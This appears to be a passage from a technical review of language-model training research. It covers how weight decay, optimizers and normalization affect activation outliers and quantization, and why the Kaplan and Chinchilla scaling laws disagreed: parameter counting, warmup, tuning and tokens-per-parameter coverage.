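Ahmadian and colleagues first tried their experiments at 410 million parameters, which would have taken much less compute. They saw almost no degradation at that size, so they moved to 6 billion. A team with only enough compute for the smaller models might have concluded that weight decay has no effect on quantization.

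A cause can operate at every model size but have a visible effect only in large models. Suppose, using invented figures, that lowering the weight decay triples the largest activation at every model size, and that rounding harms accuracy only when neighboring levels are more than 0.2 apart.

| Model | Largest activation | Distance between levels | Accuracy falls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, high weight decay | 5 | 0.04 | No |
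| Small, low weight decay | 15 | 0.12 | No |
| Large, high weight decay | 20 | 0.16 | No |
| Large, low weight decay | 60 | 0.47 | Yes |

Weight decay has the same effect on activations in both models, but its effect on accuracy depends on size because the large model starts closer to the threshold. Testing only the small model would hide the cause, and testing only large models with low weight decay would make size look like the whole cause.

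One way around this is to measure the activations themselves. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) did so in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, using a model of only 51 million parameters. They studied massive activations, which are extreme values at one or a few tokens (usually including the first) rather than at nearly all of them. Their peak size was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the weight decay, so ten times more decay makes the peak about a third as large. The same exponent appears in weight decay's role in learning-rate transfer. If outlier features also scale as λ^(−1/2), the hundredfold range of weight decay that Ahmadian and colleagues tested would change their size by a factor of ten.

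Small models still have to train long enough to show activation outliers. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, McClendon and colleagues found that the few largest activations kept separating from the rest until the end of its 143,000 training steps. Their own models trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps and never reached that stage.

Another option is to quantize more harshly, as Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) did in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. Their 4-bit weights made the damage measurable at 160 million parameters. They were testing a related claim, that models become harder to quantize as they train on more data. They held the learning rate constant until the end of training, and quantization error rose sharply as they lowered it. The error finished at about the same level whether the model had seen 10 or 100 billion tokens. The 3-billion-parameter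 SmolLM3 showed the same pattern over trillions of tokens. Earlier studies had apparently mistaken much of the learning-rate schedule's effect for an effect of data.

### Adam and normalization

Weight decay limits how large activations become, but it doesn't explain why a few dimensions grow so much more than the others. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) attributes the uneven growth to an interaction between Adam and the transformer's normalization steps. Adam's weight-by-weight updates treat individual dimensions separately. The SOAP optimizer first rotates the weights into directions it learns from the gradients, so its updates no longer line up with single dimensions.

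They trained 125-million-parameter models with each optimizer. They also tested a new "outlier protected" block, which removes the standard normalization steps, scales down each layer's output, and separately keeps attention from focusing on a single token. The table shows perplexity before and after 8-bit quantization.

| Transformer block | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.40 → 59.0 | 14.80 → 16.43 |
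| Outlier protected | 14.96 → 15.60 | 14.71 → 14.87 |

Changing either the optimizer or the block prevented most of the damage, and changing both nearly eliminated it, which is strong evidence about the cause. The damage was easy to see in a model less than a third the size of the one in which Ahmadian and colleagues saw almost none, but the two teams used different training recipes, quantizers and measures of performance. Removing dropout made quantization worse in He and colleagues' standard model, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues found that more dropout did more harm.

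To test the block in a larger model, He and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with AdamW. They measured kurtosis, which is 1 when all dimensions have equally large activations and rises when a few dominate. Kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard block and stayed below 10 with the new one, at about the same training loss. The models were trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so the result shows that the block works at this size but not that it would keep working through a full training run.

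In a longer run, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, combining Muon with changes to normalization and the embedding layer (*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*). The model tolerated 4-bit quantization much better than one trained with Adam. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't separate the optimizer's contribution from that of the architecture.

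### Artifacts or a useful function

Outliers look like an accident of training if changing the optimizer removes them without harming the model. Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) take this view in *S2D*. They found worse outliers in image models trained longer with AdamW, and linked the outliers to a few directions that the weight matrices amplify far more than the rest. Penalizing those directions during fine-tuning reduced the outliers while maintaining accuracy.

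In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that outliers are useful because they let the model rescale a token's other activations through normalization. The usual normalization step divides a token's activations by their root mean square. If a token has 999 activations of size 1 and one of size 100, the root mean square is about 3.3, so the ordinary activations shrink to about 0.3. A larger outlier would shrink them more, and a smaller one less. The model then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. In one model, this weight was as low as 0.004 for the outlier dimension but near 1 for most others, so the outlier contributed little directly.

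To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter models and capped the activations. Training failed with a cap of 100, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. They then added a small gate that lets the model rescale activations directly. In a model that already had a similar gate in its attention layers, the new gate cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss. In a 24-billion-parameter model, it raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8, and the advantage remained after 4-bit quantization.

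Both views imply that a model can do without extreme outliers. Both are also compatible with the 2022 finding that deleting outliers ruins a trained model, since a model can come to depend on something that arose by accident in training. The views differ on whether something has to replace the outliers. Qiu and colleagues think a model needs another way to rescale its activations, though they don't explain why rescaling helps. Chavan and colleagues suppressed outliers without adding a replacement, but their models could adapt during fine-tuning and may have kept milder outliers that were still large enough to rescale activations.

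The results of He and colleagues don't settle this either. Their new block matched the standard one without its normalization steps, but its other changes may have provided the control that outliers otherwise give. The SOAP result is harder for Qiu and colleagues to explain, because the standard block had far smaller outliers and a lower perplexity without a gate. However, SOAP generally trains models better than AdamW, which could hide a small harm from losing the outliers. Adding the gate to models trained with each optimizer would help distinguish these explanations. The gate should also help the models trained with SOAP if rescaling is useful in itself, but it should help them much less if it only corrects a problem that AdamW creates.

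## The disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

Activation outliers came largely from training settings, although they looked like an effect of model size. Similarly, how researchers counted parameters and trained their smallest models produced much of the apparent size effect in the most influential advice on how large to make a language model.

The question was how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for parameters in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. (The third estimate relied on the fit that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected,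 and the corrected constants give 0.51.) For a hundredfold increase in compute, the two recommendations are:

| Exponent for parameters | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 29 times more | 3.5 times more | Falls by 88% |
| 0.50 | 10 times more | 10 times more | Unchanged |

The Kaplan and Chinchilla recommendations move further apart as compute budgets grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes Kaplan's as a pair of formulas, which give about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens for the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher. DeepMind used the same amount to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks. This settled which recommendation was better for large models, but it didn't explain why the earlier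 experiments had favored larger models trained on fewer tokens.

### How embeddings change the exponent

Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding layer out of their parameter counts because models of different depths then followed a single trend. When they included embeddings, the loss seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as the number of parameters.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show that this choice distorts the exponent in small models. The embedding layer's size grows in proportion to the model's width, while the other layers together grow as depth times width squared. If depth grows in step with width, that is width cubed, so embedding parameters grow as the cube root of all the others. Using the sizes of the Chinchilla models, they estimated that

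total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N here excludes embeddings. If N is 10 million, its cube root is about 215, so embeddings add 10.2 million parameters, just over half the total. If N is 10 billion, the cube root is about 2,150, and embeddings add only 1%.

The last column below uses Pearce and Song's formula to calculate the exponent researchers would measure near each size if they assumed the corrected Chinchilla law but left out embeddings.

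| Parameters without embeddings | Embedding parameters | Embedding share of total | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 4.7M | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10M | 10.2M | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100M | 22M | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1B | 47M | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 10B | 102M | 1% | 0.52 |

Leaving out embeddings raises the exponent in two ways. First, the remaining parameters grow faster than the total. When the total parameter count of a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters increases tenfold, its non-embedding parameters increase 41-fold.

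The second is that enlarging a tiny model looks like an inefficient use of compute. Adding 1% to those 1 million parameters raises the total by only 0.45% but counts as 1% more compute per token. With a small budget, it therefore seems best to train an even smaller model on more text. This distortion fades in larger models, so the best model size seems to grow steeply with the budget.

To check whether this could account for the published result, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss law to simulate training curves for 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, roughly the range in the 2020 study. Fitting one power law to the simulated results without embeddings gave an exponent of 0.78 with the corrected constants and 0.74 with the original ones. These are close to the exponent published in 2020, even though the true exponent of the Chinchilla law is about 0.5.

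They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when embedding parameters were counted and 0.74 when they were not. These models were tiny and had a context length of only 16 tokens, so the simulation is the more important evidence.

### The output layer, warmup and tuning

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 setup with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and corrected it one step at a time. This approach took more compute, with over 900 training runs on two datasets. Each row below keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

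| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the 2020 study | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Output layer included in the compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings tuned by size | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for their large batch size.

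The output layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Unlike the embedding layer, it does a lot of arithmetic. Leaving it out made compute estimates about 10% too low for the largest models and 90% too low for the smallest.

Warmup lasted 3,000 steps at every model size, or 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than about 79 million parameters would finish training before its warmup ended. Small models therefore had to train for longer than would otherwise have been best. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

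The batch size was also too large for small models. With about 524,000 tokens per batch, a 5-million-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens takes only about 190 steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues had offered a different explanation, the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 study lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens, even when evaluating much shorter training runs. They argued that this made the loss of short runs higher than it needed to be. Matching the decay to each run lowered the loss, but it changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent reaches 0.50 in the final row of the table without any decay. Pearce and Song also found that decay had little effect on the exponent in their tiny models.

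All the errors that mattered shrink as models grow. The output layer becomes a smaller share of the compute, a fixed warmup becomes a smaller share of training, and the choice of settings matters less. An error confined to small models can still change the fitted exponent. Suppose the true exponent is 0.5 and the experiments cover a thousandfold range of compute. If the estimated best model size is five times too small at the lowest budget and correct at the highest, a line through those two points has an exponent of 0.73.

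How much each correction changes the exponent also depends on the order in which researchers make the corrections. When Porian and colleagues used tuned settings but kept the original compute estimate and warmup, the exponent was 0.72. Tuning therefore lowered the exponent by about 0.12 when it came first, compared with 0.07 when it came last, so the table doesn't show what percentage of the disagreement each error caused.

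### How much counting matters

Lourie and colleagues conclude that tuning matters far more than how parameters are counted, which seems to conflict with both studies. They fitted the loss law using six ways of counting parameters, which differed in whether they included the embedding layer, the output layer and the compute used for attention. All six gave a reasonable law. With four randomly chosen hyperparameter settings per model size, no law was visible. A law appeared with 64 settings, but it predicted the loss of larger models accurately only with 256.

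Small models need such large searches because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings come within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A random search of four settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding one that close in the smaller model and a 73% chance in the larger one. Using the same small search at every size makes the small models look worse than they are and the trend with size look steeper than it is.

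Lourie and colleagues attribute the easier tuning of larger models to a fall in the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter near the best result, to about one. According to the theory they use, the expected error after M random trials shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is that number. Quadrupling the number of trials would halve the error if γ were four, but cut it to a sixteenth if γ were one. They tried to model how the best hyperparameters change with model size but had no consistent success, so they recommend tuning each small size separately.

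Their finding about counting is compatible with the earlier ones because they measured how well a fitted law predicts the loss of larger models, while the Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute was about how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Two ways of counting can fit the same losses equally well and still lead to different divisions of the budget.

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) studied models whose artificial neurons send binary signals. They fitted scaling laws to the same training runs using three different parameter counts. The exponent was 0.75 when they excluded the embedding and output layers, 0.62 when they included only the output layer of the two, and 0.56 when they included both. All three laws fitted about equally well. Changing which parameters were counted was enough to move the exponent across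 nearly the whole range between the Kaplan and Chinchilla values, although the estimates were not very stable. With both layers counted, the exponent was 0.45 when they used two compute budgets, 0.54 with three and 0.56 with all four.

Tuning can also affect the exponent. In Pearce and Song's tiny models, the exponent rose from 0.49 to 0.58 when every size used the same learning rate instead of its own best one, even with all parameters counted.

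### What is still disputed

Researchers broadly agree that Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 was too high, but not on which parameters to count. Pearce and Song recommend counting all of them, partly because embeddings store useful information about words. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that leaving out embeddings reduced the error in predicting a larger model's loss by more than a factor of four. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, found that the effect of leaving them out varied with other choices in the analysis. The best count may also depend on whether the goal is to predict loss or to divide a compute budget between model size and data.

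It is also unclear how much of the original disagreement came from counting. Pearce and Song can explain nearly all of it by counting alone, while Porian and colleagues also needed to correct warmup and tuning. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that changing the counting was enough to move between the two results in two-layer transformers, and suggests that the other factors may matter more in deeper ones.

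One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three approaches to finding the best model size was to train models of several sizes on each compute budget, fit a parabola to the losses, and take its lowest point as the estimate. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in such fits when the true curve is asymmetric or the tested sizes aren't centered on the best one. The exponent is unaffected if the bias multiplies the estimate by the same factor at every budget, but it will be wrong if that factor changes steadily as budgets grow.

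### Fits along a single ratio

The choice of which models to train can also make a fitted law unreliable. Many studies train every model at the same number of tokens per parameter, often 20, which makes the effects of parameters and data hard to tell apart.

Suppose both exponents in the loss law are 0.35. The constants A = 400 and B = 1,000 predict almost exactly the same losses as A = 600 and B = 430 for every model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the size and data terms add up to 0.53 with either pair. For the same model at 1,900 tokens per parameter, however, they add up to 0.33 with the first pair and 0.45 with the second.

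When the exponents differ slightly, the two effects can be separated in principle, but small errors in the measured losses cause large errors in the constants. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove this for four common scaling laws in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. They also trained about 1,900 models of 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. In one design, they trained models at 12 ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other design combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of data, so the ratio varied much more. Laws fitted to the second design predicted the losses of held-out models better in 97.3% of comparisons. Many of these comparisons are not independent, because they reused the same trained models with different starting points for the fit. However, the second design also had the lower average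 error in 49 of 50 combinations of text, law and training pass.

The choice of design can greatly change the recommended allocation. For models trained on Wikipedia, the first design implied that the best model size grows as C^0.36, while the second implied C^0.68. The second figure isn't trustworthy either, because that fit estimated a perfect predictor's loss as zero.

Narrow coverage of token-to-parameter ratios probably didn't cause the original disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs spanned 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter, a range that easily passes the test Kricheli and colleagues propose. Coverage is a bigger concern for later studies that use one ratio or a few similar ones. Kricheli and colleagues recommend that such studies split their runs between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400.

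Their argument is itself a claim about a scale-independent mechanism, because the proof does not depend on absolute model size. But it assumes that the fitted law has the right form, and the evidence from larger models is mixed. In ten public collections of training results, designs with broader coverage did better than narrower ones in only about half of the comparisons that used the same number of runs. None of the narrower designs for the larger models used a single ratio, so the case where the proof is strongest remains untested above 1 billion parameters.

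### Tuning rules for very small models

If small models need careful tuning, an obvious shortcut is to use a formula for the best settings. One such formula, Step Law, came from about 3,700 runs with models of 59 million to 1 billion parameters. It sets the highest learning rate in a run to

1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* tested Step Law on much smaller models and found that it typically gave a learning rate four times too high. The error shrank with model size, from a factor of 5.0 at 0.25 million parameters to 3.3 at 2 million. Using the formula unchanged across such models would therefore mistune the smallest ones most, which can change the slope of a fitted scaling law.

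A power law still described the best learning rates well, but with different constants:

0.0985 × N^(−0.508) × D^0.238

The best batch size again depended on the amount of data and not on parameter count, although it grew as D^0.93 instead of D^0.57.

The new constants may not apply all the way up to 59 million parameters. The main fit covered only 0.25 to 2.03 million, with two more tests at 5 million. Every run used the same random seed and a dataset of simple children's stories. The warmup rule and vocabulary also differed from those behind the original formula, so model size may not be the only reason for the change. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the extrapolated learning rates are similar, at 0.0010 for the original formula and 0.00075 for the new one, but the recommended batch sizes differ by a factor of three.
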